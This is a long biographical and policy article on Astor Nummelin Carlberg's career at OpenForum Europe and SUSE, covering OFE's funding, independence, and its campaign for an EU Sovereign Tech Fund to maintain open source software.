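# Astor Nummelin Carlberg, former executive director of OpenForum Europe

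## Career from the European Parliament to SUSE

Astor Nummelin Carlberg is a policy advocate in Brussels who works on open source software. He is director of open source sovereignty at SUSE, a company that sells Linux and other open source software to businesses and public bodies. Until early 2026 he was executive director of OpenForum Europe (OFE), a not-for-profit think tank that promotes open source and open standards to EU policymakers, and some outdated biographies still list him in that role. He had joined OFE by 2018.

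His work is based on the ideas that governments should pay for open source and that laws should not treat open source developers like commercial suppliers. Putting either idea into practice depends on persuading the people who write EU laws and budgets.

### Open source and how the EU makes law

Open source software is software whose licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Since anyone may pass the code on for free, a company such as SUSE makes money mainly from support, updates and integration. Much of the code in its products comes from people outside the company, including volunteers and the employees of competitors. Laws that assume a product has one supplier who sells it and can be held responsible for it are therefore hard to apply to open source. An open standard, by contrast, is a published technical specification that anyone may implement, so that products from different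 makers work together.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts proposals for EU laws. Each proposal goes to the European Parliament, whose members are directly elected, and to the Council, which is made up of national ministers. Parliament and the Council each decide what they want to change, and the law passes only if both adopt the same text. They usually settle their differences in negotiations that the Commission also attends. A regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive sets out results that each state has to write into its own law.

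An advocate has to persuade different people at each stage, starting with Commission officials before there is a proposal, then members of the Parliament and national ministries, and finally a small group of negotiators, when the argument can be about a few words. GitHub's *EU copyright update* (2018) describes such a case from the final talks on the EU's Copyright Directive. The Parliament wanted to exempt all open source development platforms from a rule that would probably have led to upload filters, while the Council wanted to exempt only not-for-profit ones. GitHub, which runs such a platform as a business, asked developers to press the Council to drop the qualifier. The company had just held an event on the subject in Brussels with OFE and the software company Red Hat, where Nummelin Carlberg welcomed the guests.

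### Education and the European Parliament

Nummelin Carlberg studied in the United States before he worked in Brussels. OpenForum Europe's speaker biography, *Astor Nummelin Carlberg*, lists a degree in political science and German literature from Middlebury College in Vermont, as well as studies at the Free University of Berlin. He speaks English, Swedish and German. Two other biographies add Solvay Business School: a longer one in OpenForum Europe's *Team*, and one that the Eclipse Foundation, an open source organisation, used for a conference in 2023. None of the three mentions a degree from Berlin or Solvay. They also give no years, so it is unclear whether he went to Solvay before, during or after his time in the Parliament.

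He worked there as an accredited parliamentary assistant. According to the European Parliament, one or more members choose the assistant and direct their work, but the assistant has a contract with the Parliament itself and works on its premises in Brussels, Strasbourg or Luxembourg. Assistants are political staff and work largely on their member's subjects.

His published biographies do not name the member of the European Parliament he worked for or give the years. His political group, his committees and the bills he handled are therefore also unknown.

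Moving from the Parliament to open source policy work, as he did, is common in this small field. Axel Thévenet and Aimilia Givropoulou, both policy advisers at OFE while he was director, had previously worked in the Parliament, Givropoulou for seven years. Sebastian Raible spent nine years there as an assistant and policy adviser before representing APELL, the European association of open source businesses, in Brussels.

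### OpenForum Europe, 2018 to 2026

Organisations that lobby the EU institutions sign up to a public Transparency Register, and their staff can obtain passes to the Parliament's buildings. The earliest record of Nummelin Carlberg at OFE is a pass that starts on 18 April 2018, listed in LobbyFacts' *openforum europe aisbl*, a page of register data on OFE. He may have joined before that date but is unlikely to have joined after it. Three more passes followed, the last of which expired in March 2024. The data show no pass for him between May 2020 and September 2021, but he was still sending out invitations for OFE in December 2020.

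His own account suggests an earlier start. He spoke of "around 10 years" in the politics of open source and open standards in Techstrong TV's *SUSE’s Ecosystem and the Global Demand for Digital Sovereignty*, an interview at a SUSE conference in Prague in the spring of 2026, which would put the start in about 2016. It is not publicly known whether he was rounding up, counting work in the Parliament, or had joined OFE well before he got a pass.

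By February 2020 he was OFE's policy director. FOSDEM's *Astor Nummelin Carlberg* (2020) lists him with that title. It is a speaker page from the large annual meeting of open source developers in Brussels, where he gave a 25-minute talk, "Engineers, Call Your Policy People!", on the lessons of the campaign against the Copyright Directive. He used the same job title to sign *EU Open Source Policy Summit 2021* (Nummelin Carlberg, 2020), an email of 10 December that invited a public mailing list to OFE's yearly conference.

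In 2020 he also helped found APELL, an umbrella organisation whose voting members are national associations of open source companies. He sits on its management board, where, according to APELL, he represents Open Source Sweden, the Swedish association. He can hardly have done so from the start. When APELL (2021) announced that Open Source Sweden had joined as an associate member on 22 February 2021, the press release already listed him as an executive board member of APELL, and someone else spoke for Open Source Sweden. It is unclear whom he represented at first. OFE itself is an advisory member of APELL because it is a think tank, not a business association.

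Nummelin Carlberg became executive director of OFE in January 2022. In *Letter from OpenForum Europe’s New Executive Director* (Nummelin Carlberg, 2022), dated 10 January, he thanked the board for its trust and named two predecessors, Graham Taylor and Sachiko Muto. Taylor, who had co-founded OFE in 2002, was stepping down as chair, and Muto, a former OFE chief executive, replaced him. Nummelin Carlberg was responsible for OFE's overall vision, activities and policy work. He also belonged to its general assembly, whose members formally constitute the association.

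When OFE announced his successor four years later, it wrote that he had been executive director "since 2022". Earlier biographies and signatures support that date, since none gives him the title and the last one before the letter, from December 2020, still lists him as "Policy Director". Only the APELL press release of February 2021 could cause confusion, because "executive" there refers to his seat on APELL's board, not to a role at OFE.

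### What "within the European Parliament" can mean

A harder conflict concerns the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which sets security duties for products with digital elements. According to his biography on the event site Sched for a 2026 conference, he has "an extensive track record in legislative work within the European Parliament", with a focus on interoperability, the AI Act and the CRA. Most readers would take this to mean that he worked on both laws while on the Parliament's staff.

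He could not have worked on the AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act as a parliamentary assistant, because he had left the Parliament by the spring of 2018. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when he had been at OpenForum Europe for at least three years. It proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, by which time he was running the organisation.

The phrase can still be true in a looser sense if it refers to work on the bills from outside, such as talking to members and their staff or suggesting wording for amendments. The register data fit this reading. OFE declared the AI Act, the CRA and "Interoperable Europe" among the main files it followed in 2022. He held passes to the Parliament from September 2021 to September 2022 and again from March 2023 to March 2024, while the two bills were going through. The passes show that he had access, but not whom he met or whether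 any amendment goes back to him. Interoperability, the ability of different systems to work together, is the only one of the three subjects that he could also have handled as an assistant, but this is unconfirmed.

### The succession at OFE and the move to SUSE

Nummelin Carlberg's departure from OFE became public before his successor's name or his next employer did. In his farewell letter, which OpenForum Europe (2025) published as a review of the year, he called 2025 "my final year as Executive Director" and promised a successor early in 2026. He gave no reason for leaving. He wrote with some pride about the many former OFE staff who now hold posts in EU institutions, civil society and industry, and called this alumni network "one of OFE's quiet strengths".

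OpenForum Europe (2026) named Laszlo Igneczi as Nummelin Carlberg's successor on 30 January. Igneczi, a Hungarian official, had spent ten years as director of the BEREC Office, the EU agency that supports Europe's telecoms regulators. Muto announced the appointment that morning at the opening of OFE's policy summit in Brussels. Nummelin Carlberg had learned EU law-making in the Parliament, whereas Igneczi knew it from the Council, where he had represented Hungary in working parties and chaired three of them during the country's 2011 presidency. Igneczi started on 1 February, so Nummelin Carlberg's tenure lasted a month beyond the "final year" mentioned in the letter. Under the plan OFE announced, Nummelin Carlberg was to stay until the end of March to help with the handover.

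SUSE (2026) announced his new job on 3 March, about four weeks before that handover was due to end. The press release described him as "most recently executive director of OpenForum Europe", and in it Muto already counted him among the "OFE alumni", but he had probably not started at SUSE yet. In the Prague interview, he said he thought he was in his fifth week at SUSE and that the EU's technological sovereignty package was a month away. The Commission published the package at the beginning of June, which places the interview in late April or early May and his first day around the end of March, in line with OFE's plan.

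His full title in the press release was "director, open source sovereignty and community engagement". The post is in a new digital sovereignty team within SUSE's strategy organisation. Digital sovereignty here means a state's or organisation's ability to control the technology it depends on, including the ability to change supplier. SUSE announced his appointment alongside that of Nicholas Dimotakis, the new head of global technology sales, as part of a reorganisation of its technology and product work. Thomas Di Giacomo, the chief technology and product officer, said the two hires would help keep SUSE's product plans in step with customers' problems.

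SUSE is a commercial company, whereas OFE had declared in the Transparency Register that it did not represent commercial interests. Nummelin Carlberg has described his new work mostly as answering questions. He told Techstrong TV that governments and large companies in critical sectors come to SUSE for its knowledge of open source, and that SUSE "is not inherently a lobbying organization". When the interviewer asked whether his job included approaching public bodies together with SUSE's partners, he said "Absolutely". Sched lists his job as leading SUSE's "engagement with European institutions". According to APELL's (2026) summary of a talk in Utrecht on 30 June 2026, Jutta Horstmann, co-chief executive of the Heinlein Group, counted SUSE, OFE and Red Hat among the handful of organisations with staff who work full-time on open source policy advocacy in Brussels. Her statement is about some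 of SUSE's employees and his is about the company as a whole, so the two do not strictly contradict each other. But hers better describes what has stayed the same in his career, which is open source policy advocacy.

He spoke at the Utrecht conference as "Director of Open Source Sovereignty". The second half of his original title is missing there and on Sched. This is more likely an abbreviation than a change of role, because he had already introduced himself with the shorter title in Prague, a few weeks into the job. There is no public sign of another move since.

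Nummelin Carlberg stayed on APELL's board after joining SUSE, although the association does not admit companies as members. APELL's report on the Utrecht conference, for which SUSE was one of two top-tier sponsors, lists him among the association's five directors. He represents Open Source Sweden, which APELL's general assembly raised from associate to full voting member on the morning of the conference.

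## OpenForum Europe: its mission, supporters and work

OpenForum Europe (OFE) is a think tank that says it champions "the transformative power of open technologies in society" (Sivan Pätsch, *Become OFE's Administrative and Office Coordinator*, job advertisement, November 2026). It argues for a Europe in which user choice, fair competition and open innovation lead to digital sovereignty, competitiveness, resilience and growth. Its five "Openness Principles" are user-centricity, competition, flexibility, sustainability and openness.

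OFE used to describe its mission more narrowly. In the EU Transparency Register, as LobbyFacts recorded it in April 2024, OFE wrote that it had started in 2002 to speed up the use of open source software by businesses, consumers and governments, and that its main role was now to promote open standards. The 2026 description uses the broader term "open technologies" instead of naming either one, and gives digital sovereignty more prominence.

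### Founders, members and legal form

Graham Taylor, Basil Cousins and Robert Blatchford founded OFE, according to Wikipedia's *OpenForum Europe*. Taylor had been a director at the computer company ICL, now Fujitsu, and ran OFE until he retired as chief executive in 2016. His successor, Sachiko Muto, had joined in 2007 and was responsible for government relations. According to Interoperable Europe's *Sachiko Muto, Chief Executive Officer of OpenForum Europe*, she then spent five years in California before returning to Brussels to become chief executive. Muto replaced Taylor as chair in 2022, and he stayed on as emeritus chairman. She has a doctorate in standardisation policy and is also a senior researcher at RISE, a Swedish research institute.

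OpenForum Europe's *Privacy policy* describes OFE as an international non-profit association under Belgian law (AISBL). Taylor's biography on the OFE website mentions a company, OFE Ltd, with legal and fiscal responsibility for the organisation. Parts of that biography are out of date, and it is unclear whether the company still has a role.

All members of OFE's General Assembly are individuals, and no company has a vote, though members may well sympathise with an industry. In December 2025 there were nine, including Nummelin Carlberg, Pätsch, Muto and Taylor. According to OpenForum Europe, several of the others have a background in business, including Tony Ford, who was a lawyer at IBM in Britain for nearly 35 years, and Richard Archer, who owns a firm that gives small companies a route to public contracts. It also says that Shane Coughlan set up the legal department of Europe's main free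 software NGO and that Efthymios Altsitsiadis teaches at Copenhagen Business School.

### Think tank, trade association or lobbying firm

Think tanks, trade associations and lobbying firms all try to influence EU law and differ mainly in whose interests they promote. Under the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, a trade association promotes the collective interests of its members, who are usually companies, while a lobbying firm acts for clients. A think tank normally counts as non-commercial, which usually means it works in the public interest and most of its members, affiliates or partners do not seek profit. A non-profit association that speaks for businesses still represents commercial interests.

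OFE registered as a non-commercial think tank. Organisations fill in their own register entries and the register's staff check them, but an entry is not an official endorsement.

OFE differs from a trade association mainly in having no member companies, though the distinction is less clear in practice. *Participate*, an older OpenForum Europe page on ways to join in its work, says that corporate supporters take part in its "strategic discussions" and in one place calls them "Corporate Members". OFE also helps to run a trade association, APELL, and in November 2026 wanted to hire a coordinator who would support board meetings for its associated organisations.

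Some of OFE's services resemble those of a lobbying firm. On the same older page, it offered companies and governments a paid review of public policy, with a monthly report, and promised to act as a client's "eyes and ears". OFE offered to monitor policy for clients, but not to put their case to the institutions. It is not publicly known who bought the service or whether OFE still sells it.

"Think tank" is the best of the three labels, as long as it does not suggest detached research. OFE declared 11 people working to influence the EU, equal to 9.75 full-time posts. Under the register's guidelines, this count excludes staff who only do research or coordinate projects. Even at the end of 2025, after a year of hiring, OFE's whole team was 14 people, including trainees and administrative staff. So most of its staff probably did some advocacy, which the rules allow non-commercial bodies to do.

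### Supporters and money

OFE's members govern it, its supporters back it, and its partners work with it. Under the older scheme, corporate supporters paid an annual subscription based on the company's size and the benefit it gained, starting at €1,000 for small firms. Partners were organisations with compatible aims, such as national open source groups or consumer organisations, and project partnerships covered single pieces of work. The terms are now used more loosely. OpenForum Europe's *Support OFE* calls the organisations that give money "long-term partners" and says others can help with ideas or contacts instead, so a supporter may not have paid anything.

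OpenForum Europe's *Supporters and partners* describes its supporters as open source foundations, small European companies, global industry and people from the open community. Several joined while Nummelin Carlberg was director. *Linux Foundation Europe becomes OFE supporter* mentions that Sony Europe and Nextcloud, which makes open source collaboration software, joined in the same year as Linux Foundation Europe. In February 2024 he welcomed Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the Matrix.org Foundation, which looks after an open standard for messaging. Nummelin Carlberg (2024), in *Mozilla and the Matrix.org Foundation join OFE as Supporters*, argued that open source groups in EU policy debates needed to cooperate more because policymakers were increasingly asking for their views.

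The register data include sums only for 2021, the year before Nummelin Carlberg became director. OFE had a total budget of €370,573 and named one large funder, the European Commission, whose two grants of €33,500 and €32,600 made up about 18% of it. Non-commercial organisations must name any contributor whose combined payments exceed both €10,000 and 10% of the budget. So if the entry was complete, no company gave OFE more than about €37,000 that year.

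That still leaves some €304,000 without a named source. OFE listed its main types of funding only as "EU funding" and "Other", so the rest could have come from many small subscriptions, from contracts or from both. It declared no lobbying costs, but it may still have spent money on lobbying, because since September 2021 organisations that register as non-commercial have only had to state their total budget.

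Research for public bodies is another source of income. OFE and the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI carried out a study for the Commission on the economic impact of open source, published in 2021. OFE also appears to work on the Commission's Open Source Observatory (OSOR), which follows open source in public administrations. In November 2025 OFE used social media to announce the observatory's new reports on Serbia and Romania, and its list of appearances for that year includes an OSOR presentation in Zagreb. This is probably contract work, but the terms and fee are not known. Public procurement contracts do not have to appear in the Transparency Register.

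### The question of independence

Campaigners against corporate lobbying distrust think tanks that take money from technology companies. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Is Big Tech lobbying you?*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, warns that funders may influence these think tanks' events and reports. The campaigners worry that a company's position carries more weight when it seems to come from an independent expert.

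In *Uncovering Big Tech's hidden network*, Silva, Vranken and Bank looked at who had registered for Commission workshops in March 2024 on the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that restricts the largest online platforms. One in five participants had links to the companies under scrutiny, and eight of the nine think tanks present received money from them. The original article accused most participants of hiding these links. A later correction withdrew part of that accusation, because the Commission had released incomplete documents and many people had disclosed their ties, but the finding about funding still stands. Silva and her co-authors single out think tanks other than OpenForum Europe, such as the Centre on Regulation in Europe.

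The clearest case of a sponsor with an interest in OpenForum Europe's (OFE) research is the 2025 study of an EU Sovereign Tech Fund (EU-STF), a proposed EU fund to maintain critical open source software. GitHub helped pay for the study, as OFE disclosed in a public letter calling for the fund. GitHub hosts a lot of the software that such a fund might support, and it belongs to Microsoft, one of the companies that the Digital Markets Act restricts. Companies that build on open source code gain when taxpayers help maintain it, so GitHub had an interest in the subject, though that does not make the study wrong.

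SUSE became an OFE supporter while Nummelin Carlberg was director. He said then that OFE was "keen to enhance the collaboration" with the company on European policy, according to OpenForum Europe. He later went to work for SUSE. Nothing suggests that the support and the job were connected, but they show how closely OFE and the industry are linked.

OFE has answered the objection only briefly. It calls itself independent, stresses how varied its supporters are and points out that support need not be financial. Other think tanks go further. The Centre for European Reform's *Integrity statement* forbids researchers to lobby for donors and promises funding varied enough that no one source can sway the results. Open Future, a foundation that works on similar subjects to OFE, publishes the amounts of its grants, for example €210,000 from the Open Society Foundations for 2021–2022. OFE could make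 a stronger case, because companies have no vote and none seems to have paid a tenth of its budget in 2021. These facts are good evidence that no single company controls it. They are much weaker evidence of its independence on questions where most open source companies agree, such as more public money for open source, so OFE's research on those questions is best read as well-informed advocacy.

The Commission's money creates the opposite risk, that OFE will hesitate to criticise a funder it is trying to persuade. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

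### Events and alliances under Nummelin Carlberg

OFE's largest event is the EU Open Source Policy Summit, a one-day conference in Brussels. It began in 2015 as a small workshop, and the 2022 edition, the first after Nummelin Carlberg became executive director, had 600 participants and 38 speakers, according to Wikipedia. In-person attendance is by invitation, but anyone can apply to watch online. OpenForum Europe's *EU Open Source Policy Summit* (2025) lists Commission officials, members of the Parliament, industry leaders and open source professionals among the guests. The summit takes place alongside FOSDEM so that policymakers and programmers are in the same city for a few days.

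The Capital Series takes the same discussions to national capitals. OFE held events in Poland and Denmark in 2025, and Nummelin Carlberg announced Cyprus and Ireland for 2026. The order follows the presidency of the Council, which rotates among member states every six months. The country holding it chairs most of the meetings where national governments negotiate EU laws, so its officials are especially useful contacts for advocates.

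OFE also tries to build a body of research to use in policy debates. Its OpenForum Academy connects academics with policymakers through a network of fellows appointed by their peers. The academy held its 2025 symposium in Rio de Janeiro in November. There, OFE started a research partnership with the Open Knowledge Foundation and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source. OFE gave that year's Basil Cousins Award, named after one of its founders, to Wei Wang for contributions to open technology.

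OFE co-organised the 2024 conference OSPOs for Good at the United Nations in New York. An open source programme office (OSPO) is a unit in a company or public body that manages its use of, and contributions to, open source. In 2025 the UN held its first Open Source Week, where OFE staff spoke on panels and led smaller sessions. OFE also endorsed the UN's Open Source Principles.

OFE joined the Digital Public Goods Alliance on 3 June 2024 (Digital Public Goods Alliance, 2024). The alliance promotes open source software, open data and other open resources that help countries reach the UN's development goals. Nummelin Carlberg said OFE would bring "a distinctly European perspective" and connect European experience with policy innovation elsewhere. According to the alliance, he saw the movement as a "natural ally" because OFE was increasingly bringing together different open source voices. OFE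 promised to encourage more European projects to register as digital public goods, to research and advocate for open source programme offices (OSPOs), and to join global debates on how to fund and govern widely used open source software.

According to his review of 2025, OpenForum Europe (OFE) took part in more than 30 events that year, from Tokyo to Brasília, and hired two policy advisers, a communications analyst and three trainees. The review has no figures for OFE's income or for changes to laws that OFE helped bring about.

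### Standards

Standards were one of OFE's core topics long before he arrived, and he made them more prominent in his last year. OFE has a seat on the Commission's expert platform for standards in information technology. Three of its six recorded meetings with senior Commission officials between 2014 and 2019 were about standards. The register data show no such meeting from then until April 2024, more than two years into his time as director, but they exclude meetings with lower-ranking officials, who do much of the work on a proposal.

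In 2025 OFE held two events on the planned reform of Regulation 1025/2012, the law on how Europe makes its standards. One was about whether the EU needed a new standards organisation. Three bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, now write the European standards that companies can use to show that their products comply with EU law. Open source projects fit badly into this system because they often develop software faster than a formal committee can agree on a text.

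The Commission has since proposed a regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. Writing for OFE in October, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* and expected open source organisations to benefit significantly. OFE wants quicker, more modern procedures and a system that takes account of open source as a major way of developing software. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, and OFE plans to advise both.

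### OFE after his departure

The other work has also continued under his successor, Laszlo Igneczi. On 13 October 2026, OFE held the Irish edition of the Capital Series at a theatre in Dublin. The speakers included Louise McKeever, the Irish government's chief information officer, and Dimitri Lorenzani, a Commission official. Thébert (2026), in *From Brussels to Dublin*, reports that Lorenzani said 80% of Europe's critical technologies come from outside the EU. Lorenzani described sovereignty as the freedom to choose the best technology without depending on a single provider, which is close to OFE's position.

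OFE is also helping to organise the EU policy room at FOSDEM 2027. The other organisers include APELL, GitHub, Mozilla and Linux Foundation Europe, according to the Open Source Initiative's *FOSDEM 2027* (2026). The next policy summit is on 29 January 2027, during OFE's *EU Open Source Week 2027* programme. The summit's main topics are public procurement, open hardware and EU funding for open source maintenance. The last of these was the subject of OFE's main report in Nummelin Carlberg's final year.

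## The argument for public spending on open source

Nummelin Carlberg and OFE want governments to help fund the maintenance of open source software and to employ people who understand how open source works. They argue that open source makes Europe considerably richer, but that the companies and public bodies that benefit pay too little for maintenance, the routine work of fixing bugs, closing security holes and keeping old code compatible with new systems. They also argue that open source makes it easier for Europe to leave the few foreign suppliers it depends on for much of its technology.

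### What open source is worth

The main evidence for the economic gains comes from *The impact of Open Source Software and Hardware on technological independence* (Blind, Böhm and colleagues, 2021), a study that OFE and Fraunhofer ISI carried out for the European Commission. It estimates the effect of open source on the EU's GDP in 2018 at between €65 billion and €95 billion.

They could not observe how much open source each country used, so they counted how much it wrote. Their data came from GitHub and covered the years 2000 to 2018, for up to 28 EU countries (including the UK) and seven others, among them the United States and China. They counted both commits, which are recorded changes to code, and the people who made them. They then took a standard model of economic output and added open source as a further input. In simplified form:

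log(output) = α·log(capital) + β·log(labour) + γ·log(open source contributions) + other factors

Here γ is the percentage change in output associated with a 1% change in contributions. For all EU contributions combined, γ was about 0.04 for commits and 0.06 for contributors. So 10% more commits was associated with 0.4% more GDP, and 10% more contributors with 0.6% more. EU GDP was about €15.9 trillion in 2018, so these increases equal roughly €63 billion and €95 billion.

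The range is therefore the estimated gain from a 10% rise in contributions, not the value of all open source in use, though people often quote it that way, including in the debate on the AI Act. In *Open Is Sovereign*, Columbro (2025) presents it as open source's annual contribution and then adds another €100 billion for a 10% rise in contributions, although both numbers come from the same estimate. Columbro runs Linux Foundation Europe, an OFE supporter.

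The study is decent evidence that the benefit of open source is large, but its estimate of the size is shaky. Blind and colleagues could assign only about half of the contributors to a country, and they had to assume that people who write open source also use it. A bigger reason for caution is that, in the same equations, a 10% rise in research spending in the rest of the world goes with a fall of roughly 9% to 14% in a country's GDP. They attribute this to tougher foreign competition, but an effect of that size is hard to believe.

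Blind and colleagues also estimated a cost-benefit ratio of slightly above 1:4, counting the contributors' time, hardware and other capital as costs. In *How the EU’s Tech Sovereignty Package Finally Puts Open Source*, OFE staff Gates, Givropoulou and Karhu (2026) overstate this result as a return of four to five euros on every euro of public investment. Most of the contributors worked for companies, so the ratio does not show what a government grant would yield.

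Nummelin Carlberg is not one of the study's seven authors, who include Sachiko Muto and Sivan Pätsch of OFE, and the acknowledgements do not mention him. The claim that he "co-authored" it comes from the episode notes for the Sustain podcast *Astor Nummelin Carlberg of OFE on the Economic Impact of Open Source* (17 June 2022). He was OFE's policy director when the study came out, so he may have helped without credit, but his only documented role was promoting it afterwards.

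On the podcast he summed up the study's message as "Open source is a good investment." He called open source "a greenfield for policy makers", who still had to work out how to engage with it. He also said that research and access to data on open source were "still severely underfunded", and the gaps in the study's own data support his point.

### Who pays for the upkeep

Investing in open source can be good for Europe as a whole but bad for the investor. Blind and colleagues found that a 10% increase in commits from the rest of the world was associated with about 0.7% higher GDP in an EU country, while a 10% increase in the country's own commits was associated with about 0.3% lower GDP. They attribute the loss to local companies paying to write code that competitors everywhere can use for free. Each user then has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. The loss is less certain than the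 gain, because it was not statistically significant when they counted contributors instead of commits.

OFE's second large study, *Funding Europe's Open Digital Infrastructure* (2025), is about the consequences for maintenance. Gates, Tridgell and colleagues accept that private money has broadly sustained open source, but argue that it fails for the components whose breakdown would do the widest damage. These often depend on volunteers or on people who maintain them on top of a day job. In a foreword, two managers at Mercedes-Benz, which uses a lot of this code itself, agree that far too few commercial users contribute.

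Companies contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source worldwide, according to a Harvard estimate cited by Columbro. The argument for public money is therefore strongest for neglected components and much weaker for popular projects that large companies already staff.

### Digital sovereignty and buying European

The political case rests more on dependence on foreign technology than on GDP. According to the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), the EU spends €264 billion a year on IT products and services, mostly proprietary ones from the United States that only their owners may change. European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there, while three American companies hold over 70%.

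Digital sovereignty includes the ability to change supplier, which buying European does not guarantee. A ministry that buys closed software from a European company may be as stuck as it was with an American one, because nobody else can maintain the product. If it uses open source software, even software written mostly by Americans, it can keep the code and hire another company to maintain it. Blind and colleagues also point out that a foreign government can hardly cut off access to code that is already public.

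Nummelin Carlberg defines sovereignty by the ability to leave. In his Prague interview with Techstrong TV, he used the phrase "exit velocity" and asked, "How fast can you leave a situation you're not happy with?" He said states had always cared about sovereignty, but IT now belonged in the same conversation as energy, defence and food security.

By then he worked for SUSE, which sells the kind of software he recommends. He was sitting next to Hayley Wienszczak, who runs SUSE's partner programmes and had just launched a "sovereign" specialisation for companies that build services on its products. He said that 94% of the business customers in research he had seen considered open source extremely critical to sovereignty or resilience. SUSE has an obvious interest in that finding, and he did not explain how the researchers had chosen the customers. He was already linking open source to digital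 sovereignty at OFE, before he joined SUSE.

To leave a supplier, a government also needs engineers who know the code. Without them, the right to fork a project, meaning to copy it and develop the copy independently, is of little use. Columbro calls forking insurance and wants Europeans to take part in the shared project instead.

### Expertise inside government

Open source programme offices (OSPOs) are meant to help with this. Blind and colleagues reviewed government policies in Europe, Asia and the Americas and found that attempts to bring open source into the public sector had often failed. Laws that required public bodies to develop or reuse it tended to come without practical guidance. The convincing successes were in administrations that had made open source a core part of going digital.

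They recommended that the Commission fund a network of up to 20 open source program offices (OSPOs), at least ten of them in public institutions. Cities and regions could compete for the money. They also wanted the Commission's existing OSPO to advise officials who draft laws, because EU policy had unintentionally harmed open source in the past. That would give developers a contact inside the administration before a proposal is finished.

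On the Sustain podcast, Nummelin Carlberg discussed a narrower use for open source programme offices (OSPOs), in which they and their networks could together release more data. This would help with the lack of data he had complained about earlier in the episode. An office that records which open source software its administration runs can supply the usage figures that the 2021 study lacked, and a funder could use the same records to find the most important components.

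### The proposed EU Sovereign Tech Fund

OFE released a study of an EU Sovereign Tech Fund (EU-STF) on 23 July 2025 (Gates, 2025, *OFE Publishes Landmark Study Calling on Funding Europe’s Open Digital Infrastructure*). Nummelin Carlberg led the study with his OFE colleague Nicholas Gates and is one of its nine authors. The others come from Fraunhofer ISI, the European University Institute and GitHub.

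GitHub and the Digital Infrastructure Insights Fund funded the study, and Felix Reda of GitHub's policy team co-wrote it. GitHub writes in *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund* that it commissioned the study. Gates and colleagues disclose the funding and Reda's role but do not use the word "commissioned". GitHub was already campaigning for a European sovereign tech fund by then.

The model for a European fund is Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which started in 2022 and had put more than €23.5 million into over 60 projects by the time of the study. The projects include cURL, which transfers data between computers, and OpenSSH, which secures remote logins, according to *Investing in Open Source sustainability* by the Open Source Initiative (OSI). OSI joined OpenForum Europe in asking for such a fund when the European Commission consulted the public on the next EU budget.

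Gates and colleagues propose a fund of at least €350 million over seven years, or €50 million a year. It would pay for maintenance, security and improvements, and would map which components Europe depends on. They want the fund to have several sources of money, little bureaucracy, flexible grants, transparency and political independence.

They leave open which of two legal routes to take:

- **A central EU fund.** The EU would create a new body by law and reserve money for it in its long-term budget. This could raise large sums and would be highly visible, but it needs legislation.
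- **A shared structure.** Member states would pool national and EU money, possibly with contributions from industry, for example in a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal body for joint projects. This needs no new law and would stay closer to the German model.

The EU could also combine the two. A consortium could start sooner, but its income would depend on which governments chose to join.

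Nummelin Carlberg and Gates presented the work for OpenForum Europe (OFE) at the OpenSSL Conference on 8 October 2025, under the title "Should Governments Pay for Open Source Maintenance? A European Answer". That month OFE also published an open letter, signed by dozens of organisations, asking the EU to set up the fund. In the letter, OFE described the fund as essential to Europe's autonomy and resilience, and warned against complacency. The signatures show broad support among groups that work with open source, but do not show that any government was willing to pay.

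### What the EU has decided so far

The EU has adopted much of the argument but has not created the fund. The European Commission's open source strategy, published on 3 June 2026 as part of the technological sovereignty package, promises an "Open Source Maintenance Instrument" to help maintain and secure essential components and enable Europe to fork projects. The passage gives neither a sum nor a date. The Commission also wants to strengthen its own OSPO and the network of public-sector OSPOs, and it encourages member states to let theirs advise on procurement.

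The European Commission will draw up a list of the most exposed open source dependencies with help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. One of its measures of success, set out in an annex, is the share of those dependencies that the new instrument supports. The Commission has set no target for this share.

The strategy is not a law, and its funding depends on the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which national governments must adopt unanimously, with the Parliament's consent. Gates, Givropoulou and Karhu put planned spending on the whole strategy at €2 billion over seven years. That is two and a half times the €800 million the Commission counts for open source in the current budget, but the €2 billion also has to cover training, start-up support and much else. The three call the planned spending welcome but insufficient and hope for more from the European Competitiveness Fund, for which the Commission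 has proposed €409 billion. The budget talks were still going on when they wrote in June.

The shared route has moved faster. The Digital Commons EDIC, an initiative of France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, was established in October 2025 and is running a pilot of the EU-STF, according to Gates, Givropoulou and Karhu.

Free software groups, which campaign for the same freedoms that open source offers, found the strategy too weak. The Free Software Foundation Europe wrote in *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026) that its success would depend on binding rules, long-term funding and a meaningful role for civil society. The French association April complained in *Despite its good intentions, the European Commission is missing the opportunity* (2026) that the Commission would not defend a rule giving free software priority in the public sector.

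SUSE had also asked for a binding rule, in *An Open Letter from Europe's Open Source Industry*. In the letter, its chief executive, Dirk-Peter van Leeuwen, called for requiring public bodies to check for a suitable open source product before considering a proprietary one. Such a rule would bring SUSE customers. Public funding for maintenance helps the company less directly, since its competitors can use the same repaired code.

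### Objections to public money

If governments pay for maintenance, companies may decide that they no longer have to. Gates and colleagues reply that public money would add to private money, and they want industry to contribute to the fund. Their argument is supported by the fund's size, since €50 million a year is less than 1% of what companies already contribute worldwide. The fund could still displace private money at a single project whose largest user was about to pay. Public money had not deterred at least one German company, SAP, which was setting up its own scheme for small projects three years after the German fund began. But in *Funding Europe's open digital infrastructure*, a talk at FOSDEM in early 2026, a GitHub speaker said that the German government was still paying for its fund alone, without the hoped-for contributions from industry or other EU countries.

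Another worry is that politicians will choose the projects. Gates and colleagues want the fund to be politically independent but also aligned with the EU's strategic goals, and the two can conflict. A widely used but unglamorous library may lose funding to a European product that a minister can present to the press. The planned list of exposed dependencies would help, provided the Commission publishes it and bases spending on it. Blind and colleagues also worried that grants could disrupt communities in which people choose their own tasks. They suggested competitive, time-limited grants, and thought that officials should have to earn their standing in a project like anyone else.

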